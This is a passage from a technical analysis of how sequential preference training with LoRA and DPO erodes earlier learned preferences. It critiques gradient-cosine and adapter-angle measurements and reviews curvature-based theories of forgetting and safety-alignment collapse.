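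Bhandari and colleagues report no gradient norms, so we cannot check whether 16 is realistic. They capped the gradient norm at 1.0 during training, but the cap scales down larger gradients before the optimiser uses them, so we cannot infer their original norms from it.

The required gradient norm is probably lower than 16. The cosine comes from individual batches, and the total length of the individual steps is greater than the net displacement because much of their movement cancels. In the extreme case where all 281 steps are equally long and orthogonal to each other, the path is $\sqrt{281}\approx 16.8$ times as long as the displacement, or about 75. If each of those steps has a cosine of −0.007 with the margin's gradient, a gradient norm of about 1 is enough, because the small part of each step that lowers the margin adds up while the rest partly cancels.

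The other margins give a rough idea of the scale of the gradient norms. In the same run, the harmlessness margin rose by 0.971 over a displacement of 4.47, so its gradient norm must have been at least 0.22 somewhere on the straight line between the two checkpoints. The same calculation for harmlessness in PKU-SafeRLHF gives at least 2.7. These are lower bounds, which the norm would match only if the run moved straight along the gradient, and they come from other objectives. Still, they suggest that a norm of 1 would not be unusual, and they don't rule out 16.

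A cosine of −0.007 is therefore equally compatible with a negligible slope effect and with one large enough to explain the whole preference loss. Reporting the inner product, or the two gradient norms alongside the cosine, would have narrowed this down without extra computation, since calculating the cosine already requires them.

### Noise from small batches

The measured cosine of −0.007 may be imprecise because each gradient in the comparison came from a small batch. The Stage 2 gradient came from at most 32 pairs, or 8 in UltraFeedback. For the earlier objective, Bhandari and colleagues used one fixed batch. They chose its size to fit the available memory but do not report it.

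A batch gradient consists of a signal, the average gradient over the whole dataset, and noise from the particular pairs drawn. The noise in two independent batches is almost perpendicular, so it adds little to the inner product in the cosine's numerator. But it lengthens both gradients, which increases the denominator. If $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the shares of the two squared norms that come from signal, and $c$ is the cosine between the signals, then

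$$\text{measured cosine}\approx c\,\sqrt{s_1 s_2}.$$

If both gradients have a signal share of 5%, a true cosine of −0.3 produces a measured cosine of −0.015, and a measured cosine of −0.007 corresponds to a true cosine of −0.14.

In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) derive a closely related result for the cosine between successive gradients in a single reinforcement learning run on a language model. When the signal changes slowly, the true cosine is close to 1, so the measured cosine roughly equals the signal share. They warn that a low raw-gradient cosine "alone does not certify stability".

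Their formula suggests that we can calibrate measured cosines using the cosine between two batches from the same objective. Rao and Rachuri report two such same-task baselines, +0.040 and +0.006. If those are the signal shares, the shrinkage factor between the two tasks is $\sqrt{0.040\times 0.006}\approx 0.015$. A measured cosine of −0.007 would then correspond to a true cosine of about −0.45, which is substantial opposition.

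*Decentralized Instruction Tuning* (2026), however, finds a mean cosine of 0.847 between gradients from 200 examples and gradients from 1,000 examples across 100 vision-and-language tasks. If the 200 examples were among the 1,000, the noise in one example's gradient would have about 110 times the squared length of the signal, and the signal would make up about 23% of the squared length of a 32-example batch gradient. A measured cosine of −0.007 would then correspond to a true cosine of only −0.03, which would make the noise objection much weaker.

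These estimates of the signal share differ by a factor of almost forty. Supervised examples from one dataset push the model toward a common style of answer, whereas a DPO gradient subtracts the rejected response's gradient from the chosen one's, which cancels much of what they share. DPO should therefore have the lower signal share, as Rao and Rachuri's figures suggest. The square-root growth of the displacement also fits noisy gradients, but nobody has published the signal share for these eight runs.

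Averaging the five to eight readings does not solve the problem, because each reading shrinks by about the same factor and so does their mean. Averaging the gradients before taking the cosine would help, because the noise partly cancels, but the remaining noise must still be corrected for. *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (2026) notes that the squared length of an average over $M$ batches still contains a fraction $1/M$ of the noise. With five batches of pure noise, an uncorrected estimate would give a signal share of 20%. The earlier objective would also need fresh batches, since any peculiarity of its single fixed batch affects every reading.

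The cosine can also depend on which examples go into the two gradients. *Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning* (2026) studies models that predict several properties of molecules. When two properties shared fewer than 30% of their molecules, the gradient cosines no longer correlated significantly with how the tasks were related. The two HH-RLHF sets share 0.86% of their prompts. This is a serious objection to using the cosine to judge whether helpfulness and harmlessness conflict as goals, because a difference in prompts can make the gradients orthogonal whatever the goals are. It matters less for explaining preference loss, because stage 2 trains on its own prompts and the gradient on those prompts is the relevant one.

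### Runs in which the preference grew

Laboratories check an instrument on a positive control, a sample known to contain what they are looking for. If the instrument detects nothing in that sample, a negative result elsewhere is only weak evidence of absence. The experiment by Bhandari and colleagues contains something close to a positive control, although they do not use it as one.

In UltraFeedback, Stage 2 raised the earlier objective's mean margin by 6.9 in one order and 7.8 in the other, at least thirteen times the largest fall in HH-RLHF. On balance, the steps in those runs must have had a positive component along the gradient of the earlier margin. If the cosine measured this alignment well, it should have been clearly positive, but it was +0.004 and −0.001 in the two orders.

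The large gains in UltraFeedback could have occurred despite a cosine near zero for several reasons. Noise may have hidden a substantial alignment between the gradients, since UltraFeedback had the smallest training batches and its readings should have shrunk the most. The gradients may have been so large that a tiny cosine was enough. Or the fixed batch may have contained few of the confident pairs on which the gains were concentrated. In each case, a cosine near zero is compatible with a very large change in the earlier preference, so it would be inconsistent to treat one as evidence against a much smaller loss from the same source in HH-RLHF.

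This is the strongest of the objections, partly because it requires no assumption about gradient norms or noise. However, UltraFeedback shows only that the measurement can miss alignment. Someone could argue that it would have detected opposition better, for instance because HH-RLHF's batches were four times as large. Four times as many pairs per batch would raise the signal share on the Stage 2 side by at most a factor of four. Because of the square root in the formula, this would at most double the measured cosine, which is not enough to support the inference.

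Research on joint training has found similar results. *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (2023) trained models on several tasks at once and counted how many pairs of tasks had a negative gradient cosine in each epoch. Whether these conflicts occurred did not correlate well with the models' performance. This is only indirect evidence about sequential training, because joint training keeps correcting the model on every task.

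A control would take little compute. One could draw two fresh batches from the earlier objective, swap the chosen and rejected responses in one of them, and compute the cosine between their gradients. At the start of Stage 2, every pair in the diagnostic loss has the same weight, so the swap reverses the gradient exactly and the true cosine is −1. If the measured cosine were −0.05, then readings of −0.007 elsewhere would suggest a true cosine of roughly −0.14, assuming similar noise in both objectives. If it were −0.6, they would suggest almost no opposition.

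### Whether −0.007 could be chance

High dimension might seem to settle the matter in favour of a real effect. Two random vectors with $P$ independent entries have a cosine with mean zero and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{P}$. The adapters have 83,886,080 parameters, which gives

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{83{,}886{,}080}}\approx 0.00011.$$

By this standard, −0.007 is 64 standard deviations below zero, and readings that look negligible are overwhelming evidence of opposition.

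By the same standard, the cosine of −0.001 from the second UltraFeedback run would be significant at nine standard deviations, but its sign is wrong, since the earlier margin rose by 7.8 in that run. That alone suggests the standard is wrong.

In practice, gradient noise does not spread evenly over all 84 million directions, although the calculation assumes it does. *Rethinking LoRA Initialization for Robust Asymmetric Learning Rates* (Liao and Yu, 2026) shows that a single token gives the matrix $A$ a gradient whose rows are all multiples of the same input vector. The 32 rows therefore don't vary independently. Different prompts also share words and formatting, which pushes their gradients into common directions.

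Altaf measured how concentrated full updates are using stable rank, which is the sum of a matrix's squared singular values divided by the square of the largest one. Singular values are the strengths of the independent directions in which a matrix acts. As a fraction of its maximum, stable rank averaged 0.436 for random matrices and 0.053 for the updates that DPO made to Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model. The strongest direction held 5.8% of the update's squared size, compared with 0.6% for noise. These figures describe finished updates from training all the weights, not gradients from LoRA, but they make a model of evenly spread noise hard to defend.

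If gradient noise effectively occupies $d$ directions instead of $P$, cosines that arise by chance have a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is 0.007 when $d$ is about 20,000. Whether the HH-RLHF cosine is noise or signal depends on whether $d$ is 20,000 or 20 million, and no theoretical argument determines $d$.

The spread across repeated measurements would answer the question directly, but Bhandari and colleagues report only the mean for each run. *Multi-Task Learning for Metal Alloy Property Prediction* (2025) measured cosines at every training step over 200 epochs and five seeds, and reports two of them as 0.002 ± 0.026 and 0.002 ± 0.019. A spread of that size would exceed the magnitude of every mean cosine in the HH-RLHF runs, although results from small models trained on materials data do not transfer to an 8-billion-parameter language model.

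A better null comparison would keep the same prompts and responses but swap the preference labels on a random half of the pairs, so that no consistent preference remains. Repeating the measurement with many such swaps would show how far the cosine can be from zero when there is no consistent preference to oppose but the gradients still have the structure of real ones.

### Adam's steps are not the raw gradient

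Stage 2 probably didn't move the parameters along the gradient, so even a perfect measurement of the two gradients would leave the direction of its updates uncertain. Bhandari and colleagues do not name their optimiser, but the training library they used defaults to AdamW, a version of Adam. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) uses AdamW for DPO, with the same cap on the gradient norm.

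Adam keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of recent gradients and one of their squares, and divides the first by the square root of the second. Parameters with small gradients therefore take steps about as large as parameters with big gradients, as long as the gradients keep the same sign. On the first step, the two averages contain a single gradient, so every parameter moves by almost exactly the learning rate.

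An example with two parameters shows the consequence. Let the later gradient be $(10, 1)$ and the earlier one $(1, -10)$. Their inner product is $10 - 10 = 0$, so the cosine is zero. Plain gradient descent would leave the earlier loss unchanged to first order. Adam's first step, with learning rate $\eta$, is $-\eta(1,1)$. The earlier loss changes by

$$(1,-10)\cdot\big(-\eta(1,1)\big) = 9\eta,$$

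so it rises. Adam has in effect replaced the later gradient with $(1,1)$, whose cosine with the earlier gradient is −0.63. With $(-1, 10)$ as the earlier gradient, the same step would have lowered the earlier loss by $9\eta$. The optimiser can turn apparent orthogonality into harm or into help.

Song and colleagues prove more generally that a group of parameters can contribute very little to the length of the raw gradient and still receive steady, full-sized steps. In their illustration, the group carries one millionth of the gradient noise, but within it the signal is ten times as strong as the noise. The cosine between successive raw gradients is then about 0.0001, yet Adam moves the group almost as consistently as if there were no noise. They call this an algebraic illustration and did not measure such a group in a language model.

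LoRA may well create a mild version of the same imbalance. The gradient for $A$ is proportional to $B$, and the gradient for $B$ is proportional to $A$. Since $B$ starts at zero and remains small after Stage 1, the gradients for $A$ should be several times smaller than those for $B$. The raw cosine therefore mainly reflects the gradients for $B$. But nearly half of the trainable parameters are in $A$, and Adam updates them in steps of about the same size as those for $B$. Changes to $A$ could therefore worsen performance on an objective while barely affecting the cosine.

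Momentum also makes Adam's steps differ from the single-batch gradients that Bhandari and colleagues compared. With the usual settings, Adam mostly averages gradients from the last ten or so batches, which reduces their noise. Each step should therefore have a higher share of signal than a single-batch gradient, and any opposition should be stronger in the steps than in the measured cosines. One could avoid these complications by recording the parameters before and after each step and taking the inner product of the actual change with the earlier gradient.

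### What the adapter angles compare

The adapter angles and relative movements mostly compare Stage 2 with random starting values, because the untrained adapter already has an expected length of about 48.9. This length is calculated assuming the default initialization in the PEFT library, which Bhandari and colleagues used. PEFT's documentation for LoRA, the method of Hu and colleagues, supports this assumption, as does the initialization formula in PyTorch, which PEFT is built on.

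One can use the same starting length to estimate how far Stage 1 moved the adapter. In the UltraFeedback run with instruction following first, the length after Stage 1 was 49.44. If training moved the adapter at right angles to its random start, Pythagoras gives

$$\sqrt{49.44^2 - 48.88^2}\approx 7.4.$$

Stage 2 then moved it by 16.12% of 49.44, or about 8.0, which may be as much as all of Stage 1 moved it. The reported 16% therefore doesn't mean that Stage 2 disturbed only a sixth of what the model had learned.

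The estimate is rough because it subtracts two nearly equal numbers. The assumptions also seem slightly off, because the lengths after Stage 1 in HH-RLHF and HelpSteer2 are between 48.77 and 48.86, just below the assumed starting length of 48.88, and movement at right angles can only increase the length. If the true starting length was 48.7, Stage 1 in UltraFeedback moved the adapter by about 8.5, which doesn't change the conclusion.

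In HH-RLHF, a complete reversal of Stage 1 would have given a cosine of only about −0.09. The published value of −0.007 therefore corresponds to undoing about 8% of Stage 1, if the rest of Stage 2's changes were in unrelated directions. But a slight shrinking of the random entries during Stage 2 would produce the same value without any reversal, so the cosine can't distinguish the two.

Subtracting the random start and comparing the Stage 1 movement with the Stage 2 movement would be a clear improvement, but it requires a saved copy of the untrained adapter, or the random seed and identical software to recreate it. The random start also affects the adapter's output after training. Liao and Yu split the output of LoRA adapters into a part that passes through the initial random $A$ and a part that depends on changes to $A$. The first part dominated in their fine-tuning of two Llama models,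 with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. Training largely consists of learning a $B$ that uses the random entries of $A$.

This favours comparing the products $BA$. *HRP* (2025), a study of LoRA initialisation, points out that fine-tuning performance depends on the multiplied-out adapter. *Rethinking Adapter Placement* (2026) expresses the first-order change in the loss as the inner product between the full weight matrix's gradient and the change in the effective weights. $BA$ is also zero before training, so no random offset dominates the comparison.

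The memory cost that deterred Bhandari and colleagues from comparing products is avoidable, because finding angles does not require storing the full matrices. For the adapters $B_1A_1$ after Stage 1 and $B_2A_2$ after Stage 2, the inner product of the full matrices is

$$\langle B_1A_1,\;B_2A_2\rangle = \operatorname{tr}\!\big[(B_1^{\top}B_2)(A_2A_1^{\top})\big],$$

where the trace, tr, is the sum of the diagonal entries. At rank 32 both brackets are 32 by 32 matrices. Three such inner products per weight matrix, summed over the model, are enough to compute the length of each stage's movement and the angle between them. The saved adapters contain everything required, so anyone who has them could do the calculation without further training.

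Even with the right measure, the distance the adapter moves would be poor evidence of what the model learned or how much of an earlier preference Stage 2 removed. Altaf ran DPO once with real preference labels and once with half the labels swapped at random, which leaves no preference to learn. The two updates had almost the same shape, with stable ranks of 0.053 and 0.055. Only a comparison that took direction into account could distinguish them, and an angle is informative only when it is measured against a direction that matters to the earlier objective.

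### How much opposition would have shown

The near-zero cosines are still some evidence against strong opposition that persisted through Stage 2, since it would probably have made them noticeably negative. How strong the opposition would have had to be depends mainly on the signal share. The table shows the measured cosine that the shrinkage formula predicts when both gradients have the same share.

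| Signal share | True cosine −0.1 | True cosine −0.3 | True cosine −0.6 | True cosine −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | −0.025 | −0.075 | −0.150 | −0.250 |
| 5% | −0.005 | −0.015 | −0.030 | −0.050 |
| 1% | −0.001 | −0.003 | −0.006 | −0.010 |

The most negative mean in the eight runs is −0.007. This rules out all but very weak opposition if the signal share is 25%. At 5%, it rules out a steady cosine of −0.3 or lower. At 1%, it is compatible with a true cosine of −0.7 and rules out only a near-exact reversal. One PKU-SafeRLHF run gave +0.028, which suggests that the method can detect a value well away from zero, at least in a dataset with an unusually strong signal.

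Near-exact reversal is also the least plausible kind of opposition on other grounds. If harmlessness training in HH-RLHF had simply reversed helpfulness training, a harmlessness gain of 0.971 should have come with a helpfulness loss of about the same size, but the loss was half that. In Stage 1, harmlessness training applied to the base model lowered the helpful margin by 0.508, almost exactly as much as it did after helpfulness training (0.503), so the loss was much the same whether or not there was a trained preference to undo. This fits a moderate and fairly stable pull against helpfulness, which small-batch cosines could easily miss. It would also fit a side effect of harmlessness training that has little to do with what Stage 1 taught.

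## Damage that comes from curvature

Curvature can weaken a preference even when the slope along the displacement is zero, through the second-order term of the Taylor expansion, $\tfrac12\delta^\top H_1\delta$. This can happen in two ways. In static damage, Stage 2 moves the parameters along a direction in which the earlier loss curves upward. In path bending, Stage 2 training starts in a harmless direction, but the curvature of the later loss turns it toward a sensitive one.

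### Static damage at a minimum

At a minimum of the earlier loss, the slope is zero in every direction. Moving a distance $s$ along a direction with curvature $h$ then raises the loss by $\tfrac12 hs^2$. For example, the loss $50a^2+0.005b^2$ has a curvature of 100 along $a$ and 0.01 along $b$. Moving 0.1 from the minimum raises the loss by 0.5 along $a$ but only 0.00005 along $b$. A step of the same length that points mostly along $b$, with a tenth of its squared length along $a$, still raises the loss by 0.05. Nearly all of that increase comes from the small component along $a$.

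In a real network the sensitive directions rarely coincide with single parameters. They are the eigenvectors of the Hessian with the largest eigenvalues, and each eigenvalue is the curvature along its eigenvector. Mirzadeh, Pascanu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning*, used the largest eigenvalue to bound the damage:

$$L_1(\theta_1+\delta)-L_1(\theta_1)\;\lesssim\;\tfrac12\,\lambda_{\max}\,\|\delta\|^2 .$$

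The paper assumes that training on the first task has converged, which removes the slope term. The bound, half the largest curvature times the squared length of the displacement, is exact only if the whole displacement lies along the sharpest direction. It is expected to be loose because the paper treats the displacement as a random vector relative to the first task's eigenvectors. In a high-dimensional space, such a vector spreads over all of them, so the increase in the first task's loss depends on the average curvature. If one direction out of 1,000 has a curvature of 100 and the rest are flat, the bound for a displacement of length 1 is 50, but a random displacement of that length increases the loss by 0.05 on average.

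To test the link between curvature and forgetting, Mirzadeh and colleagues trained small networks on handwritten digits, shuffling the pixels differently for each task. When they used settings that favour flat minima, such as dropout and a decaying learning rate, on both tasks, their forgetting measure was 1.61. It rose to 4.77 when they used ordinary settings on only the second task, and to 12.45 when they used them on only the first. The settings for the first task mattered more than those for the second, as the bound suggests. However, these settings also change how far the parameters move, so the comparison does not isolate curvature.

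### Sharper safety tasks in a language model

*Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting* (Ung, Sun and colleagues, 2024) applied the same idea to Llama-2 7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. The researchers paired each of three safety tasks with each of three capability tasks and ran supervised fine-tuning on every pair in both orders. The capability tasks were ARC, a set of school science questions, and two sets of common-sense questions, CommonsenseQA and CommonsenseQA 2. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each safety task lost when a capability task followed it.

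| Safety task, trained first | Lost after ARC | Lost after CommonsenseQA | Lost after CommonsenseQA 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen (recognising toxic statements) | 6.87 | 3.98 | 38.05 |
| BBQ (answering without social bias) | 43.45 | 46.85 | 13.52 |
| SaFeRDialogues (responding well to criticism) | 3.21 | 0.84 | 4.36 |

The average loss was 17.9 points. In the opposite order, the capability tasks lost 3.8 points on average, and five of the nine changes were losses of less than half a point or small gains.

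Ung and colleagues then estimated the largest Hessian eigenvalue after training on each task alone, using power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the Hessian until the vector points along the sharpest direction. Each Hessian–vector product takes about as much compute as a few gradient calculations and can be found without computing the full matrix. Training on ToxiGen and BBQ ended in markedly sharper minima than training on the capability tasks. Training on SaFeRDialogues ended in a flatter one, and the model forgot it least of the three. Across tasks, sharpness accounted for 85% of the variance in average forgetting ($R^2=0.85$).

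This is suggestive evidence for static damage, but it comes from only six tasks, which differ in format and difficulty, and Ung and colleagues estimated each Hessian from 50 training examples. Sharpness is also not a general property of safety training, since other researchers have measured flatter curvature after it.

Sharpness at the end of the first task is the same whichever task comes next, so it also can't explain the differences within a row of the table. ToxiGen lost almost ten times as much after CommonsenseQA 2 as after CommonsenseQA, while BBQ lost much less. The direction or length of the second task's displacement must therefore matter a lot. Ung and colleagues point out that ToxiGen and CommonsenseQA 2 both have two possible answers. After training on CommonsenseQA 2, the model's accuracy on ToxiGen was 53%, barely better than chance, so it may have lost the ability to use the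 answer format rather than its knowledge of toxicity.

In the HH-RLHF runs of Bhandari and colleagues, helpfulness declined more than harmlessness, although the adapter moved equally far in both. If sharpness matters for preference training too, a sharper earlier loss after helpfulness training could explain the difference. Nobody has measured the curvature of either loss.

### Why updates fall along sensitive directions

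Mirzadeh and colleagues expected the displacement to be random relative to the sensitive directions. In the networks tested by Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning*, it was far from random. They measure how strongly an update favours sensitive directions with the ratio

$$\alpha = \frac{\delta^\top H_1\delta\,/\,\|\delta\|^2}{\operatorname{tr}(H_1)/n},$$

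where $n$ is the number of parameters. The numerator is the curvature along the update, and the denominator is the average curvature over all directions. A random update has $\alpha=1$ on average. In the example with 1,000 directions, an update with a tenth of its squared length along the sharp one has a curvature of 10, against an average of 0.1, so $\alpha=100$. At a minimum, the damage is then

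$$\tfrac12\;\alpha\;\cdot\;\|\delta\|^2\cdot\frac{\operatorname{tr}(H_1)}{n},$$

which is $\alpha$ times what a random update of the same length would do.

Peng and colleagues trained image classifiers of several designs on one group of classes and then on another. Nearly 10% of the new task's first update, by squared length, lay in the sharpest 0.06% of directions for the old task. The ratio $\alpha$ was on the order of 1,000 and stayed high over the first 80 steps. It was also high when the old task was classifying images and the new one was judging the sentiment of film reviews, so similarity between the two tasks' data cannot be the whole explanation.

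They also compared the actual rise in the old loss with what the slope and the curvature each predicted. The slope predicted little of the rise and sometimes predicted an improvement. The second-order estimate captured much of the early rise but fell short of the total, so higher-order terms contributed too. Random updates of the same length caused almost no forgetting at the short displacements they tested. But the random updates that Altaf added to a language model were as long as a whole round of post-training, and they did great harm.

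Peng and colleagues use the chain rule to explain why training on a new task favours the directions that matter most to the old one. The gradient for one layer's weights and the old loss's curvature with respect to those weights are both products that include the other layers' weights. Suppose a hidden layer has two units with outgoing weights of 3 and 0.1 after the old task, and both units receive similar inputs. Any error at the output, from either task, then produces a gradient 30 times as large for the first unit's incoming weights as for the second's. With a squared-error loss, the old task's curvature is 900 times as large along the first unit's incoming weights, because it depends on the square of the outgoing weight. A plain gradient step on the new task therefore puts 99.9% of its squared length into the weights to which the old task is most sensitive.

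In a large network the corresponding property is low rank, meaning that a few directions carry most of the strength of a weight matrix. Peng and colleagues analyse deep linear networks, which multiply the input by $L$ square matrices in turn with no nonlinear step between them. They assume a well-learned old task and a new task made by randomly rotating the old task's inputs. For the first step of new training they derive the approximate lower bound

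$$\alpha\;\gtrsim\;\frac{n}{2d\cdot \operatorname{erank}\!\big(\Sigma^{\,2(1-1/L)}\big)},$$

where $d$ is the width of the input, $\Sigma$ holds the singular values of the old task's input–output correlation, and the effective rank, erank, counts roughly how many of them are large.

The effect needs at least two layers. With one layer, the exponent is zero, so every singular value counts equally, the effective rank is $d$, and the bound is 0.5, which guarantees nothing. With two layers, 784 inputs and an effective rank of 10, as one might have for ten kinds of digit, the bound is 78. In experiments on digits, the alignment $\alpha$ did not depend on the old task's rank in single-layer networks, but in networks with two or more layers it was higher when the rank was lower.

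A LoRA adapter meets the depth condition because the product $BA$ is a two-layer linear network. $B$ scales both the gradient for $A$ and the earlier loss's curvature with respect to $A$, so the directions of $A$ that $B$ amplifies most after Stage 1 should be the most sensitive and receive the largest Stage 2 gradients. Peng and colleagues did not test adapters or preference training, and Adam would weaken the effect. In the example with two hidden units, Adam's first step moves both sets of weights equally far, so the sensitive weights' share of the update falls from 99.9% to 50%. That is still a large share if only a small fraction of a network's directions are sensitive.

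Some evidence from language models comes from Shu, Mu and Dai (2026), in *Why Zeroth-Order Adaptation May Forget Less*. They partly randomise each gradient by projecting it onto $q$ random directions, then rescale it so that its expected squared length stays the same. For a gradient $g_2$ and learning rate $\eta$, they prove that this reduces the expected quadratic damage by

$$\frac{\eta^2}{2}\,\frac{n}{q+n+1}\,\|g_2\|^2\,(\lambda-\bar\lambda),$$

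where $\lambda$ is the earlier loss's curvature along $g_2$ and $\bar\lambda$ is its average curvature. Since $\lambda/\bar\lambda$ is the ratio $\alpha$ for a single gradient step, randomising reduces the damage exactly when $\alpha$ is above 1.

Shu and colleagues used LoRA to train T5, an older language model, on a sequence of text classification tasks. Randomising within blocks of parameters cut forgetting from 35.57 to 7.01 percentage points in one task order and from 37.01 to 6.58 in another, with nearly the same accuracy on the final task in the second order (73.16% against 73.23%). This would be expected if ordinary LoRA updates crossed sensitive directions. But the rescaling also shrinks the average movement along the original gradient, to about 3% of its former size for a block of 1,000 parameters and one random direction. Less movement in a consistent direction could reduce forgetting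 even without unusual curvature, so the drop in forgetting alone does not show that $\alpha$ was high. Shu and colleagues recognise that the shrinkage needs separate controls.

### Paths that bend

The alignment that Peng and colleagues measured was present at the first step. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) ask what happens when the first step avoids the sensitive directions. They study safety training followed by fine-tuning on an unrelated task, and measure damage as the fall in average log-probability of the responses the safety training favoured.

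Their measure of sensitivity is the Fisher information matrix $F$, which describes how quickly the model's output probabilities change as the parameters move. If the model fits the earlier objective perfectly, $F$ equals the Hessian of the earlier loss. Let $P$ be the projection onto the most sensitive directions, $g_2$ the gradient of the new loss at the start of fine-tuning, and $H_2$ the new loss's Hessian there. Their "alignment instability condition" has three parts:

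1. **Low-rank sensitivity.** A small number of directions have a curvature of at least $\lambda$, and the curvatures of all the others add up to at most a small number $\varepsilon$.
2. **Initial orthogonality.** The new gradient hardly touches those directions: $\|Pg_2\|\le\varepsilon$.
3. **Curvature coupling.** The new loss's curvature turns the path toward them with a strength of at least $\gamma$: $\|F^{1/2}P\,H_2g_2\|\ge\gamma$.

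The product $H_2g_2$ describes how the new gradient changes as the model moves along it. In the limit of very small steps, with time $t$ equal to the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, the displacement is

$$\delta(t) = -t\,g_2+\frac{t^2}{2}H_2g_2+O(t^3).$$

Condition 2 makes the first term nearly harmless, but condition 3 gives the second term a component in the sensitive directions.

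Springer and colleagues prove two theorems from this condition. One gives the damage from a displacement that enters the sensitive directions:

$$\text{damage}\;\ge\;\tfrac12\big\|F^{1/2}P\,\delta\big\|^2-O(\|\delta\|^3).$$

This is static damage again. The other theorem says how quickly training produces such a displacement:

$$\big\|F^{1/2}P\,\delta(t)\big\|\;\ge\;\frac{\gamma}{2}t^2-\varepsilon t-O(t^3).$$

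The square of a quantity that grows as $t^2$ grows as $t^4$. Springer and colleagues conclude that early damage grows at least in proportion to $\lambda\gamma^2t^4$.

A model with two parameters shows the mechanism. Let the new loss be $-x+kxy$ and the old loss $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}y^2$, and start at $x=y=0$. The new loss has gradient $(-1+ky,\;kx)$, which is $(-1,0)$ at the start. The first gradient step, with learning rate $\eta$, therefore moves the model to $(\eta,0)$ and leaves the old loss at zero, since $y$ is unchanged. But increasing $x$ has given the new loss a slope along $y$. Its gradient is now $(-1,k\eta)$, so the second step moves $y$ to $-k\eta^2$.

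For very small steps, $x\approx t$ early on. The rate of change of $y$ is $-kx\approx-kt$, which gives $y\approx-\tfrac12kt^2$. The old loss is then

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\left(\frac{kt^2}{2}\right)^2=\frac{\lambda k^2t^4}{8}.$$

Doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16. With $k=1$ and $\lambda=8$, the formula reduces to $t^4$. The table compares $t^4$ with the exact solution and also lists the gradient cosine between the two losses.

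| Time | $x$ | $y$ | Old loss, exact | $t^4$ | Gradient cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined |
| 0.1 | 0.100 | −0.005 | 0.00010 | 0.0001 | −0.10 |
| 0.2 | 0.201 | −0.020 | 0.0016 | 0.0016 | −0.19 |
| 0.4 | 0.411 | −0.081 | 0.0263 | 0.0256 | −0.36 |
| 0.8 | 0.888 | −0.337 | 0.455 | 0.410 | −0.55 |

The cosine is undefined at the start, because the old gradient is zero, and then becomes clearly negative. Path bending can therefore explain how two objectives that start without conflict come to oppose each other, but not how they could stay orthogonal while the old loss keeps rising. In a model with millions of parameters, the cosine could be much closer to zero, and small batches could hide it. Path bending still predicts a drift toward negative values during Stage 2, but the averages that Bhandari and colleagues report cannot show this drift.

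### How well the fourth-power law holds up

The two-parameter model also shows that the law, as stated in the main text of Springer and colleagues, has an extra factor of $\lambda$. The model's coupling strength is $\gamma=k\sqrt\lambda$, because $\gamma$ already includes the sensitivity $F^{1/2}$. The damage $\lambda k^2t^4/8$ is therefore $\gamma^2t^4/8$. The proof in their appendix also gives $\gamma^2t^4$, without the extra $\lambda$.

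That proof has a larger gap. The damage theorem leaves a remainder of order $\|\delta\|^3$. Since the displacement grows in proportion to $t$, the remainder is of order $t^3$, which can be much larger than $t^4$ when $t$ is small. At $t=0.01$ it can be a hundred times as large, if the constants are similar. The lower bound may then be negative, in which case it doesn't guarantee any damage. In the two-parameter model, the old loss is exactly quadratic, so there is no remainder and the law holds. The theorems as proved do not establish the law for a language model, though a more careful bound on the remainder might close the gap.

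The theory also assumes that the starting model is optimal for every safety skill, so that its probabilities match the ideal ones exactly. Springer and colleagues call this idealised, and in an appendix they assume only that the damage from any small displacement is at least the quadratic term minus a cubic remainder. This weaker assumption still requires the earlier loss to have zero slope, because otherwise a short step downhill would lower the loss in proportion to the step's length and violate the bound. Both versions therefore exclude positive transfer to first order, so they fit the UltraFeedback runs poorly, where Stage 2 raised the earlier margin by 7 or 8.

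Initial orthogonality is also questionable. If the first update already has a sizeable component in the sensitive directions, as Peng and colleagues found in image classifiers, ordinary static damage comes first. Adding a term $cy$ to the new loss in the two-parameter model gives $y\approx-ct-\tfrac12kt^2$. With $c=0.1$ and $k=1$, the direct movement along $y$ exceeds the movement from bending until $t=0.2$. During that period, damage grows roughly as the square of time, so doubling the time multiplies it by about 4, compared with 16 for bending alone. Neither group tested which account fits language models better.

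Springer and colleagues ran two sets of experiments, each on both Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct and LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct. To check low-rank sensitivity, they computed gradients on 100 safe responses, compressed the gradients for each weight matrix to 4,096 numbers, and examined the eigenvalues of the resulting Fisher matrix. The eigenvalues fell off steeply, but part of that decline is unavoidable because 100 responses give at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues out of 4,096 if each response supplies one gradient. The evidence for low-rank sensitivity is the steep decline among the largest eigenvalues.

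In the second set of experiments, they fine-tuned both models on seven datasets and calculated an overlap score, $\delta^\top F\delta$, from the finished update. They compared this score with another language model's rating of how harmful the answers were, on a scale from 1 to 5. With full fine-tuning, the score mostly separated datasets such as bad medical advice from harmless ones such as dialogue summaries, but it did not clearly separate a set of 100 instructions that earlier researchers had selected for breaking safety. On Qwen3, fine-tuning on 100 school mathematics problems raised harmfulness from 1.24 to 3.42, close to the 3.86 for bad medical advice, even though the mathematics problems were in the low-overlap group.

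With LoRA, the score no longer tracked harmfulness clearly. Springer and colleagues offer two hypotheses for this. LoRA may introduce new dominant directions into the weight matrices, making a Fisher matrix computed beforehand less reliable. It may also strengthen the coupling, which the score does not measure. This is the paper's most relevant result for the runs of Bhandari and colleagues, because those runs used LoRA.

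Neither experiment tests path bending. A finished update can overlap with sensitive directions because it pointed there from the first step or because it turned toward them later. Springer and colleagues did not track the damage over time, so they have no measurement of the fourth power, and they did not measure the coupling strength $\gamma$. They describe second-order analysis of this kind as computationally prohibitive. That is true of the full Hessian, but the coupling requires only the product $v=H_2g_2$, which is a single Hessian–vector product of the kind that Ung and colleagues computed repeatedly on a model with 7 billion parameters. Since $F$ is an average over per-example gradients $g_i$,

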